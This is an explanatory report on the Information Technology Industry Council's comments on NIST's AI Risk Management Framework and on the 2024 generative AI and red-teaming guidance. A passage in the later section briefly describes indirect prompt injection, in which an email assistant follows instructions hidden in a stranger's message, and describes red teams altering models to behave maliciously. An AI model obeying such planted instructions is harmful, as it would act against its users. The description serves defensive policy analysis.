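# ITI's filings on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the US AI Safety Institute

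## ITI, NIST and the filings

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that represents large technology companies before governments. It dates from 1916, and Technology Magazine's *Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members. Since 2021, ITI has commented in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST writes measurement methods and technical guidance but has no regulatory authority over AI, so companies are not required to follow its AI documents.

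The best known of those documents is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published as version 1.0 in January 2023. ITI commented at each public stage of its drafting. In 2024, ITI commented on guidance NIST was preparing under an executive order from President Biden. It also campaigned for Congress to establish in law the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST.

### The association and its members

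ITI's members build and use AI systems. In its first letter on the framework, ITI (2021) described its members as hardware, software, semiconductor, network equipment and internet companies, many of which treated AI as a priority. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026), a senior vice president of ITI, told a Senate committee that the association represented 80 companies, which now included "leading frontier AI labs", the companies that train the most capable models, alongside chipmakers and cloud providers.

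ITI's members are in very different businesses and do not always want the same thing from government. In September 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic was leaving ITI. The association had urged Congress to strip three export-control bills from the annual defence policy bill, and Anthropic supported all three. An ITI spokesperson answered that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". The dispute was about chips, not NIST, but ITI's NIST filings likewise give a position that the membership as a whole could accept, which may not be the position of any one company.

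ITI's members can also write to NIST themselves. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists more than 70 companies, groups and individuals, including ITI, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Intel.

### How NIST writes voluntary guidance

Before NIST consulted anyone on the AI RMF, Congress had already directed it to develop a voluntary framework with the public and private sectors, as NIST explained in its opening notice in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 July 2021. The framework was to offer a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" rather than a single set of requirements for everybody, and organisations would be able to use it under whatever law already applied to them.

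Voluntary guidance can still become binding if someone other than NIST requires companies to follow it. NIST gives an example from cybersecurity: a company can follow SP 800-171, one of the agency's security publications, to comply with DFARS, the Defense Department's procurement rules. A legislature, a regulator or a large customer could likewise require companies to follow a NIST text on AI, so companies have a practical reason to argue over its wording even while it is voluntary.

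The July 2021 notice was a request for information (RFI), in which an agency asks outsiders for views before it drafts anything. NIST listed twelve topics, including the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, the standards already available and possible structures for a framework. After an October workshop, NIST (2021) outlined its approach in a concept paper, released on 14 December with comments due by 25 January 2022. An initial draft followed in early 2022. ACLU's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union on the second draft, dates that draft 18 August 2022. NIST announced version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 in a press release that also ran as Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

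NIST promised commenters an open process and full consideration of their submissions, but it did not promise to answer each one. Tracing ITI's influence therefore requires comparing its requests with NIST's successive texts. A match is weak evidence that ITI caused a change, because dozens of others were writing to NIST at the same time and some wanted the same changes.

The resulting framework groups its advice into four sets of activities, which NIST calls Functions. Under Map, an organisation works out what an AI system is for, where it will operate and which tasks it will support. Under Measure, it analyses and tracks the risks. Under Manage, it treats those risks, which includes responding when something goes wrong. Govern applies across the whole organisation and covers its policies, division of responsibility and culture of risk management. Each Function has categories and subcategories,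 most of which describe a result and leave the method open. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve those results.

### The filings

ITI had already commented on a NIST draft about explainable AI when the RFI appeared. Its later filings follow NIST's own calendar closely.

| Date of ITI's filing | NIST document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2021 | Request for information | AI RMF |
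| January 2022 | Concept paper | AI RMF |
| 29 April 2022 | Initial draft | AI RMF |
| Autumn 2022 | Second draft and Playbook | AI RMF |
| 2 February 2024 | Request for information under Executive Order 14110 | Generative AI, red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its flaws), synthetic content, international standards |
| 2 June 2024 | Draft Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | A companion to the AI RMF for generative AI |
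| September 2024 | Draft misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1) | Misuse of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security or public safety |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. ITI dated its letters of September 2021, April 2022 (ITI (2022)) and February 2024 (ITI (2024)). For the concept paper, DataGuidance's *USA* reports an announcement of 26 January 2022. The filing on the second draft, in which ITI also commented on the Playbook, is undated, but NIST had released that draft in August and created its page of comments on 8 November. The June 2024 date is when NIST recorded receipt. For the misuse guidance, NIST (2024) set a deadline of 9 September, and an undated news item, ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*, covers ITI's response.

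### ITI's case for voluntary guidance

The letter of September 2021 contains ITI's general position, and the later filings build on it. NIST had proposed eight attributes for the framework. It wanted:

- an open, consensus-driven process of drafting and revision
- common definitions
- plain language
- a text that organisations of any size or sector could adapt
- an approach that was "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive"
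- a fit with a company's wider risk management
- consistency, where possible, with other approaches to AI risk
- a living document that NIST could readily update.

ITI strongly supported all eight. Its reasons are more informative than the endorsement, which conceded little because Congress had already asked for a voluntary framework and NIST had no power to write any other kind.

In its comments on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), ITI argued that the field was still immature. It compared the AI RMF with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an earlier voluntary document that many companies use. The Cybersecurity Framework could refer readers to standards and practices with decades of experience behind them. For AI, ITI wrote, the standards were still under development, especially the methods for assessing, measuring and comparing data and systems. There was no consensus on what fairness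 looks like in an AI system or what would count as a reasonable effort to correct unfairness, and many harms were still unknown. ITI concluded that NIST should build the framework in stages and revise it periodically. It warned that a prescriptive approach could stifle innovation by targeting problems that the technology might solve as it matured.

This reason bears more directly than ITI's others on whether guidance should be voluntary. A regulator who wanted to require a fairness test in 2021 would have had no agreed test to require. But the same gap weakens voluntary guidance, because a company that follows it has no agreed measure to show outsiders that its system is safe or fair. ITI also asked NIST to recognise that some risks resist measurement, and that this should not stop innovation. That is debatable, because if a product goes ahead with a risk nobody can measure, the people exposed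 to that risk bear much of the uncertainty.

The argument also depends on when it was made. By February 2024, ITI could point NIST to ISO/IEC 42001, a published international standard for managing AI against which companies can seek certification. But in the same letter, ITI maintained that many parts of the AI RMF still lacked globally recognised standards.

ITI's next reason was that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. Its 2021 letter gives the example of a convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image analysis. A commercial drone with cameras can use one to avoid collisions, while somebody else can use the same type of network to identify and watch certain groups of people. The algorithm is identical in ITI's description, but the dangers are almost entirely different. ITI therefore asked NIST to consider the context in which a company deploys the system, the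 data and the optimisation function (the quantity that training tries to improve), and the goal of the product.

The example is a good argument against any rule that treats every neural network alike, but not against binding rules in general. The European Commission had by then proposed an AI law that placed duties on high-risk applications, and ITI discussed that proposal in the same letter. NIST's list of attributes included both "risk-based" and "voluntary", but a person can accept the first and reject the second, because a government can sort AI by use and still make the duties compulsory.

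ITI's remaining concern was rules that differ from country to country. It argued that accurate and fair models depend on large, varied data sets that can cross borders, and that political and regulatory divergence puts the benefits at risk. It worried most about the European proposal. As ITI read the draft, companies might have to rely exclusively on European standards to prove compliance, and the Commission could write its own specifications where it found those standards missing or insufficient. ITI also drew NIST's attention to draft regulations in Shenzhen, China, that included an approval process for AI products. It preferred "voluntary, industry-driven, consensus-based international standards" and had urged the EU to rely on them as well.

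ITI told NIST in 2024 that nearly all of its members operate globally. They have a clear interest in avoiding divergent rules, since each separate regime adds work, but ITI's 2021 letter did not quantify that extra work. Governments could reduce it through voluntary guidance, but they could also remove the divergence by agreeing on common binding rules. The argument most clearly supports using shared international standards, a field in which ITI does more than submit comments.

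### ITI's tie to INCITS

A consensus standard is a technical standard that participants in an open standards body agree on. It stays voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For AI, ITI most often recommends the subcommittee SC 42, which belongs to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC. In 2021 ITI asked NIST to draw on several texts that SC 42 was then developing, including standards on AI risk management, AI management systems and terminology.

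Americans participate in JTC 1 through the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). INCITS's *Overview* describes the committee as the central US forum for technology standards, accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and affiliated with ITI. INCITS's *Contacts/Staff* describes the secretariat as "administered/sponsored by" ITI and gives ITI's office as its postal address. The secretariat's staff also support the US technical advisory group to JTC 1, where American participants settle their country's position on international drafts. According to ANSI's *InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards*, INCITS also administers the US groups for many of JTC 1's subcommittees.

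ITI and INCITS both commented on the draft Generative AI Profile, and NIST lists them as separate submitters on the same day. The two organisations are connected, so a proposal backed by both does not have two independent supporters. But they are not interchangeable, because INCITS has a much wider base, which ANSI puts at 1,700 organisations in 13 countries.

The tie gives ITI a stake in its own advice. When NIST builds on ISO/IEC standards, it gives more authority to work that ITI helps to administer and pay for. ITI's member companies also stand to gain if they helped write a standard that NIST then recommends to others. ITI's 2021 letter recommended SC 42's work without mentioning INCITS, although INCITS states the connection on its website. This stake does not make the advice bad. Before ITI wrote, NIST had already proposed that the framework draw on existing standards, and a company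 that sells in many countries has obvious reasons to want one vocabulary for risk.

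## What ITI asked for in the risk framework, and what NIST adopted

NIST adopted several of the requests in ITI's four filings on the AI RMF, in a few places almost word for word. ITI asked three times for a separate Function for responding to incidents, but NIST did not create one. NIST also did not write criteria for judging how risky a use of AI is, which ITI had wanted from the start.

NIST's successive texts help to date each change. NIST published the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 17 March 2022, the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) that August, and the final text as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). If a passage in version 1.0 is missing from the August draft, NIST added it after the last round of public comments, so ITI's last letter is a possible source. In that letter, ITI said it was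 happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft, but the ACLU also applauded NIST for changes that reflected comments on the initial draft.

### A "Respond" Function for incidents

ITI first asked for this Function in its January 2022 comments on the concept paper. It wanted a Function devoted to what an organisation does when an AI system goes wrong, for example when a model's performance degrades, an attacker breaches the system or the system produces an unexpected harmful result. The response might include retraining the model or adjusting the metrics.

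In April 2022 ITI drew a comparison with cybersecurity, where organisations try to avoid and reduce risks but also prepare for incidents because some are inevitable. In the autumn it added that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has separate Functions for responding and recovering, since the two involve somewhat different people and processes. ITI thought placing response under Manage played down the need for a separate plan.

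NIST kept four Functions, but much of what ITI wanted is in Manage. NIST calls for procedures to respond to previously unknown risks (Manage 2.3) and clear responsibility for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use (2.4). Monitoring plans should cover incident response and recovery (4.1), and organisations should tell affected communities about incidents and errors (4.3). ITI had acknowledged that Manage already included incident response, so the disagreement was mainly about how prominent it should be. Prominence matters somewhat in practice, because NIST lets organisations choose among the categories, and a whole Function is harder to overlook than a few lines in a table.

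The request also fit poorly with ITI's wish for closer alignment with international standards. NIST's Manage Function treats response as part of carrying out a risk treatment plan, and ITI itself said that ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI, do the same.

### Systems that affect people

ITI wanted NIST to distinguish AI systems that affect people from those that do not. It gave face recognition, recommendation and hiring systems as examples of the first group. The second included systems that analyse weather data, factory defects, network bottlenecks or road conditions. ITI argued that systems in the second group typically hold no personal data and often send their results to other machines, so they may pose no privacy risks. It also argued that applying the same requirements to both groups would burden companies without a matching benefit.

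The August draft's passage on human factors dealt mostly with people who oversee AI systems, and ITI replied that this was a different subject. Version 1.0 added a paragraph making the distinction ITI wanted. Under that paragraph, organisations may give higher initial priority to systems that train on sensitive data or whose outputs affect people. They may give lower initial priority to systems that interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment.

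The evidence for ITI's influence is relatively strong here. ITI had made the request at three stages, the August draft lacked the paragraph, and NIST's description of the lower-priority group resembles ITI's examples. But NIST added a warning that systems that don't interact directly with people can still have "downstream safety or social implications".

That warning applies to ITI's own examples. Software that inspects factory products may handle no personal data, but if it misses a defect, the product can injure somebody. ITI also changed its wording between letters, from "human facing" in April to "human impacting" in the autumn. Road-analysis software fits only the second phrase, because it never interacts with drivers but can put them in danger.

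### Criteria for judging risk, and the choice of systems

In 2021 ITI asked NIST for a method to help developers and users work out the risk level of a particular use. ITI wanted NIST to supply the criteria and perhaps some examples, but wanted the organisations involved, rather than NIST, to decide whether a use was "high-risk". ITI repeated the request in 2022 and suggested that NIST start a separate process to develop the criteria if they could not go into the framework.

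NIST did not supply them. In both drafts and in version 1.0, it declined to prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It said organisations should follow their sector's rules where those exist and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had wanted a passage saying that the cost of measuring qualities such as explainability might not be justified for low-risk uses. NIST did not adopt it, although it does allow organisations to give low-risk uses lower priority.

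Two employers could therefore apply the AI RMF to the same hiring tool, set different risk tolerances and reach opposite decisions. ITI generally opposed prescriptive guidance, but on risk tolerance it wanted more specific guidance than NIST wrote. Shared criteria would also have let customers and regulators compare a company's decision with them, even if the company made the decision itself.

ITI thought it would be burdensome to cover every system, because organisations use AI in so many places. So it also asked for a category under Govern in which each organisation would decide what to include, which would have loosened the framework. In its notes on NIST's second draft, the consultancy Avanade also wanted Govern to include a clear scope.

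After the August draft, NIST added a different provision, Govern 1.6, under which an organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and funds that work according to its risk priorities. NIST also lets organisations decide how much risk management each system needs, so a company can spend little effort on a minor system, but it should first know that the system exists.

The difference between the two approaches is small while the AI RMF is voluntary, because a company can leave out any system it likes. The difference would be larger if a customer required the framework in a contract, because with ITI's category, a supplier might exclude the system the customer was buying and still claim to follow the AI RMF.

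### Comparison with the human process

In its last letter, ITI asked for a "human-baseline approach". Where AI replaces or assists people, an organisation would compare the system's risks with those of the existing process. ITI pointed out that manual processes also have bias and errors, and that many of the harms people expect from AI already appear in legal cases about human decisions. It also thought that adoption would be slower without the comparison, because organisations would lack confidence in managing the change.

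Version 1.0 has a new paragraph, headed "Human baseline", in which NIST agrees that organisations need some baseline for comparison when AI is meant to augment or replace human activity. The heading is so close to ITI's phrase that ITI is a plausible source, but the idea was not entirely new. NIST had already suggested in the August draft comparing a proposed AI system with the status quo when deciding whether to use it.

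NIST was also more cautious than ITI about what a comparison with human performance can achieve. ITI wanted the human process to be the standard for AI systems, but NIST listed the human baseline among the challenges of measuring risk, because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform tasks differently.

Comparing average error rates can mislead. An automated hiring system may make fewer mistakes than the recruiters it replaces, but if many employers buy it, it may wrongly reject the same applicant everywhere. An applicant whom one recruiter wrongly rejects may still succeed elsewhere. The human baseline helps an organisation decide whether AI improves on current practice, but the organisation still has to ask who bears the remaining errors.

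### Passages with matching wording

Two passages in version 1.0 that were not in the August draft are especially close to ITI's last letter. ITI asked NIST to mention the lack of industry consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for different uses of AI. NIST added a paragraph on the lack of consensus, using the same five words. ITI also wanted NIST to encourage developers to test different types of transparency tools, such as model cards, which describe a model and its limits. NIST added that encouragement but specified that developers should work with deployers.

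But the same comparison suggests that another passage came from Amazon. ITI had argued that the developer of a general-purpose system has less control over its effects than the deployer, and asked NIST to simplify its definitions or make this clear. Amazon Web Services proposed a sentence explaining that a developer who makes pre-trained models available can see risk differently from a deployer who puts such a model to a specific use. NIST included almost the same sentence in version 1.0.

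NIST did not accept the next sentence in Amazon's proposal, which made the deployer responsible for creating a trustworthy system. It wrote instead that all the parties involved share responsibility. Amazon is a member of ITI, so the two submissions do not come from wholly separate interests, but the wording NIST borrowed here came from Amazon rather than ITI.

### The match with ISO/IEC 23894

ITI's main proposal on standards concerned ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk. The standard was then in its final draft, which ITI considered stable enough to use. ITI expected the standard to be published in January 2023, the month NIST had set for version 1.0 of the AI RMF. It warned that using different terms for the same activities would make the AI RMF harder to apply and lead companies to duplicate work.

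If NIST would not adopt the standard's terms, ITI wanted a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one document to the parts of another. It offered a simple version:

- Map corresponds to clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, and clause 6.3, on scope, context and criteria.
- Measure corresponds to clause 6.4, on risk assessment, in which an organisation identifies, analyses and evaluates risks.
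- Manage corresponds to risk treatment, in which the organisation acts on what it found.

Amazon Web Services also proposed a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, and the two disagree.

| Stage in ISO/IEC 23894 | ITI's match | Amazon's match |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Map | Map |
| Risk criteria | Map | Measure |
| Risk identification and analysis | Measure | Map |
| Risk treatment | Manage | Manage |

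Version 1.0 partly supports both ITI's match and Amazon's. Under Map 5.1, an organisation identifies the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. This is a form of risk analysis, so it favours Amazon's match. Map 1.5 favours ITI's, because it covers risk tolerances, which are close to the standard's risk criteria. A reliable crosswalk has to match individual subcategories, since whole Functions do not correspond to single clauses. ITI's version also left out Govern, which Amazon matched to the standard's earlier clauses on leadership and roles.

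ITI also objected to how NIST divided the life of an AI system. NIST used "deployment" for everything after release, whereas ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology, has separate stages for deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. ITI argued that each stage brings different risks, such as those from handling the data within a model when an organisation retires it. In version 1.0, NIST described operation and monitoring separately from deployment. It also added a subcategory on phasing out systems safely (Govern 1.7).

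In January 2023, NIST published a crosswalk between AI RMF 1.0 and the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, separately from the framework. ITI had asked for this as a fallback if the framework itself did not include a crosswalk. ITI deserves only part of the credit, because Amazon had asked for the same thing and NIST had already planned to accept crosswalks for its online resource centre.

### Risks that nobody can measure

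In its most contentious request, ITI asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk reliably "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". It also argued that a lack of data should not justify halting all development or use of a technology.

NIST added a sentence on the point to version 1.0, stating that an inability to measure risks appropriately does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". ITI had warned only against assuming too much danger, but NIST also warned against assuming too little. NIST left out ITI's statement about halting development.

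NIST's sentence is better, because the lack of a measurement is not evidence that a risk is high or low. ITI nearly accepted this in the same paragraph, where it noted that the limits of measurement could lead organisations to overlook certain harms.

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so what an organisation should do while the probability is uncertain depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a failure could harm a million people, and the developer can establish only that its probability is below 1 per cent. The expected number of people harmed could be anywhere from almost zero to 10,000. If the worst failure could affect only 100 people, the same uncertainty gives an expected number of at most one. ITI's argument for continuing is therefore reasonable for limited and reversible harms, but much weaker for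 rare catastrophic ones.

Elsewhere in the framework, NIST says that when catastrophic risks are present or severe harms are already happening, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. The August draft had a similar passage. But it is difficult to establish that a catastrophic risk is present when there is no way to measure it, and NIST does not specify who must prove what, or how much evidence is enough to stop.

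Researchers at UC Berkeley raised a related problem in their comments on the second draft, which called for measuring and responding to the "most significant risks". They wanted NIST to cover all "identified risks", and NIST partly adopted the change. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has listed, starting with the most significant, and documents those it will not or cannot measure. Under Manage 1.3, however, it plans responses only to risks it considers high priority, so it may never plan a response to a risk that is hard to measure.

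An employer may break discrimination law even if experts disagree on how to measure the fairness of its hiring software. The lack of an agreed metric is then a reason to investigate complaints and check outcomes by other means. Version 1.0 provides for such complaints in Measure 3.3, under which people affected by a system should be able to report problems and appeal its outcomes.

NIST's work on measurement was still unfinished in 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own AI evaluations. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

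### Governance and the roadmap

ITI changed its position on governance. In its 2021 RFI, NIST asked how far the framework should cover matters such as the make-up of development teams, monitoring and evaluation, and ways for people to complain and obtain redress. ITI called these important but advised NIST to "avoid attempting to address governance issues" in the first version. It feared that more topics would unnecessarily complicate a framework that would already be long, and suggested putting the governance topics in a roadmap for later work.

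Despite ITI's objection, the initial draft of March 2022 had Govern as one of its four Functions, and NIST moved it from last place to first in the August draft. Version 1.0 covers all three matters that ITI had wanted to postpone. NIST appears to have quickly changed ITI's position on this subject. In April 2022 ITI wrote that both Respond and Govern might be appropriate, and it proposed an addition to Govern without repeating its earlier objection. That autumn it asked for a version of the Playbook for lawyers and senior executives, whom it considered critical to Govern's aims. By February 2024 it was praising the Govern Function.

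ITI asked NIST for a roadmap in 2021 and again in 2022, by which time its list of unfinished topics included unintended uses, explainability and the duties of people who evaluate AI systems. In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST promised a roadmap of priority research and further guidance. ITI's requests may have helped, but NIST had already produced roadmaps for its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks and could well have done so again anyway.

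NIST also partly addressed one topic on ITI's list in the framework itself. ITI wanted organisations to consider how people might use a system outside its intended purpose, and the UC Berkeley researchers wanted more attention to misuse. In version 1.0, NIST added the risks of use "beyond intended use" to what Map should help organisations anticipate. Both groups had asked for this kind of change, for different reasons, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

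### The revision ordered in 2025

NIST expected to formally review the AI RMF by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says the revision is in progress.

Govern 3 is the clearest target in version 1.0, because it calls for organisations to give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. Measure 2.12 is a less certain target, because it covers the environmental impact of training and managing models but does not mention climate change.

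The instruction also affects ITI's 2021 request that NIST make inclusiveness one of the framework's principles, because representative training data and attention to different groups of users can reduce bias. NIST could remove the language of Govern 3 and still keep that technical advice, since a model that performs badly for part of the population is less accurate regardless of diversity policy.

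## The 2024 filings on generative AI, red-teaming and international standards

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. The order gave the Commerce Department a list of AI tasks, several of them for NIST. The main ones were due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

| Task under the order | NIST document |
|---|---|
| A companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile |
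| Secure development practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | SP 800-218A |
| Guidelines on red-teaming and on managing dual-use foundation models | AI 800-1, the draft misuse guidance |
| A report on synthetic content | AI 100-4 |
| A plan for promoting AI standards abroad | AI 100-5 |

NIST's guidance would still be voluntary, but the order could make some of it legally binding. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and other officials were then to take steps to mandate all or part of those guidelines. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to report red-team results to the government.

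On 21 December 2023, NIST (2023) published an RFI on generative AI, synthetic content and international standards, and gave the public six weeks to answer. NIST asked what roles developers, deployers and end users should play, which kinds of documentation help whom, and whether small organisations could afford red-teaming. It also said it preferred specific, actionable information to general statements. ITI replied on the last day, 2 February 2024, with a twelve-page letter that repeatedly referred NIST to ITI's policy papers.

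### What ITI told Congress in 2023

In that letter ITI told NIST that its members were already using the AI RMF, as it had been telling Congress for months. Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn (2023) had sent technology associations a letter asking how they would implement the framework, how NIST could help, and how companies could help consumers understand AI products. Hickenlooper's office (2023) announced the letter in April 2023 in *Hickenlooper, Blackburn Call on Tech Companies to Lead Responsible AI Use*. ITI replied on 1 June and later described its reply as an outline of how members were using the AI RMF and what further support NIST could offer.

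In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023), ITI's executive vice president of policy told the Senate subcommittee on 12 September that member companies were "actively adopting" the AI RMF. He did not say how many, or describe a product that any of them had changed because of it. He also said that the framework captured many practices companies already followed, so a company could adopt it without changing much.

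Strayer wanted new AI legislation only for specific harms that existing law did not adequately cover. He listed laws that already applied, including copyright, consumer protection, product liability and civil rights law, and asked the government to look for gaps before Congress wrote new ones. He had already found a gap in privacy law, and ITI supported a comprehensive federal privacy law that would override state laws.

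He also argued that governments cannot implement AI regulation effectively without standards for measuring and evaluating models. Another witness, Dr Krishnan, drew a different conclusion from the lack of such standards. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-600*, Krishnan wanted Congress to direct NIST to develop standards for high-stakes uses such as health care and recruiting, and to require a validation report for systems in those uses. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS asked legislators to go beyond "risk-based and voluntary approaches".

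Krishnan's proposal addresses Strayer's objection about missing standards by having NIST write them as part of the same programme. Strayer's argument is stronger against a law that takes effect before the standards exist. But he set no date for finishing the standards or the review of existing law, and any gap would leave people exposed in the meantime.

ITI was open to some binding uses of the AI RMF. Strayer said ITI had encouraged the Biden administration to explore integrating the framework into federal contracts, which would make it binding on the suppliers that signed them.

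### Risks and duties in generative AI

ITI advised NIST to outline the risks unique to generative AI and the outcomes organisations would need to achieve to manage them. It also wanted NIST to show where existing documents, such as its Cybersecurity Framework, could help, which would have spared companies a second set of instructions for familiar problems.

Later in the letter, however, ITI wrote that generative AI "has not necessarily created new risks" but could worsen existing ones, such as misinformation and disinformation, by producing content at scale. If NIST had covered only unique risks, it would have had to exclude both, since people also produce them without AI. Yet scale can change how an organisation needs to handle an existing risk. For example, a team that can check a hundred suspicious posts a day needs a different method when there are a hundred thousand.

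ITI divided the work of managing risk between developers and deployers. The developer chooses the training data and tests the model, so ITI considered it best placed to manage risks in the model itself. The deployer decides what the system is for and often deals directly with users, so ITI thought it could best assess the risks of a particular use. ITI also saw a role for companies that build a model into their own products for others to use.

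ITI accepted that deployers need some of the developer's knowledge to judge a system's risks. For example, a hospital that buys a language model to summarise patients' notes knows that doctors will rely on the summaries when they prescribe, but it needs the developer to tell it how the model performed in tests. ITI suggested that developers tell deployers about the training data, efforts to reduce bias, the system's limits and intended uses, and how they evaluated it.

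But ITI also asked NIST to emphasise the risks of transparency. Attackers could exploit details of a system's algorithms and data, and disclosure could reveal personal or sensitive business information. The security concern is weaker for information that a developer gives a customer in confidence than for information it publishes, and ITI's division of duties depends on that confidential exchange. If a developer withholds too much, the deployer is responsible for risks it cannot assess.

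ITI supported disclosure to end users where AI-generated content might mislead them, as a photorealistic image can. Strayer had told the Senate that deployers should be responsible for this disclosure and that developers should not prohibit it in their terms of sale.

### Audits and measurements

ITI wanted the extent of audits and evaluations to depend on a system's risk and context, so that low-risk products would not face the same scrutiny as high-risk ones. This is sensible if someone can tell the two apart beforehand, which is difficult for new general-purpose models because evaluation is one of the main ways to discover what a model can do. ITI acknowledged part of the problem when it called for further standards work on how to determine the risk level of a specific system, such as a frontier model.

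NIST had asked about techniques for checking models, and ITI listed about ten. Several come from conventional machine learning, where a model sorts items into categories. Precision is the share of the items a model flags that it flags correctly, and recall is the share of all the relevant items that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a filter flags 100 messages as fraudulent, and 80 of them are, out of 160 fraudulent messages in total. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62.

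These measures work well when each item has a known correct label. A summary of a patient's notes can be right or wrong in many ways, so people first have to agree on what counts as an error. ITI's list also included methods that suit generative AI better, such as adversarial testing and monitoring a model after release. However, ITI did not rank the methods or say which ones fit generative systems.

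### Red-teaming and the duty to report

Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a team attacks an organisation's network to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. ITI explained that an AI red team looks for a broader set of flaws. It may write malicious prompts, try to extract training data or alter the model so that it behaves maliciously. A conventional team stops once it has stolen data, but an AI red team may then need to test whether the same weakness lets it change the model's behaviour.

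NIST had asked whether red teams should test models, systems or deployments. ITI urged NIST to distinguish between a model and a system. In a model test, the red team tries to make the model itself fail. A system test also covers the data pipeline, user interface, infrastructure and processes around the model, and ITI thought such a test might be useful in particularly high-risk situations.

The final Generative AI Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes indirect prompt injection, an attack that shows why the distinction matters. The attacker hides instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. An email assistant, for example, might follow instructions in a stranger's message. The developer could test the model thoroughly and still miss the problem, because the danger depends on which messages the assistant reads and what it has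 permission to do. Often only the company that assembled the application can test that combination.

ITI warned NIST against treating red-teaming as a "silver bullet", arguing that red-teaming alone cannot fully evaluate the societal risks of a system in real use and should accompany other practices from the AI RMF. For example, a red team can show that a hiring model gives biased answers to certain prompts, but not how employers will act on those answers.

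ITI also thought that red-teaming would become "de facto mandatory" for some companies. Under the order, developers of dual-use foundation models had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on four subjects:

- help with biological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
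- the use of software to influence real or virtual events
- a model's ability to replicate itself.

The order required companies to report test results but did not expressly tell them to run tests. ITI's description was still reasonable, because a developer with no results would have had little to report. ITI used the point to argue for flexible guidance that would not lock companies into practices that soon became outdated. But the government would have found it harder to compare developers if each had tested its models differently.

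ITI had raised doubts about the duty two weeks after the order appeared. In testimony to a House subcommittee, ITI vice president Courtney Lang asked who in the Commerce Department would collect the information, why, and how the department would protect it (Lang, 2023, *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*). Lang also questioned whether computing power is a good indicator of risk. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

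Computing power is an imperfect proxy, since developers can learn to build an equally capable model with less of it. But they can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower than its general one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its entry in the AI policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, describes it as "now defunct". The revocation withdrew the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce on which the reporting duty rested, and with it the provision that would have given NIST's red-teaming guidance legal consequences.

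In June 2026 Trump signed an order that takes a voluntary approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a framework for developers to give the government secure early access to certain frontier models. According to The Record, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, and it calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections. Those protections address one of Lang's questions from 2023, but the government now depends on developers' cooperation for access.

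### NIST's texts and ISO/IEC standards

ITI wanted NIST to take the documents it was writing under the order and contribute them to international standards work, particularly at ISO/IEC. NIST had written the AI RMF first and then published a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894. ITI argued that contributing the documents would reduce the need for crosswalks and increase American influence on the standards. It also argued that this would make better use of the limited number of American experts, who otherwise have to work on national and international documents separately.

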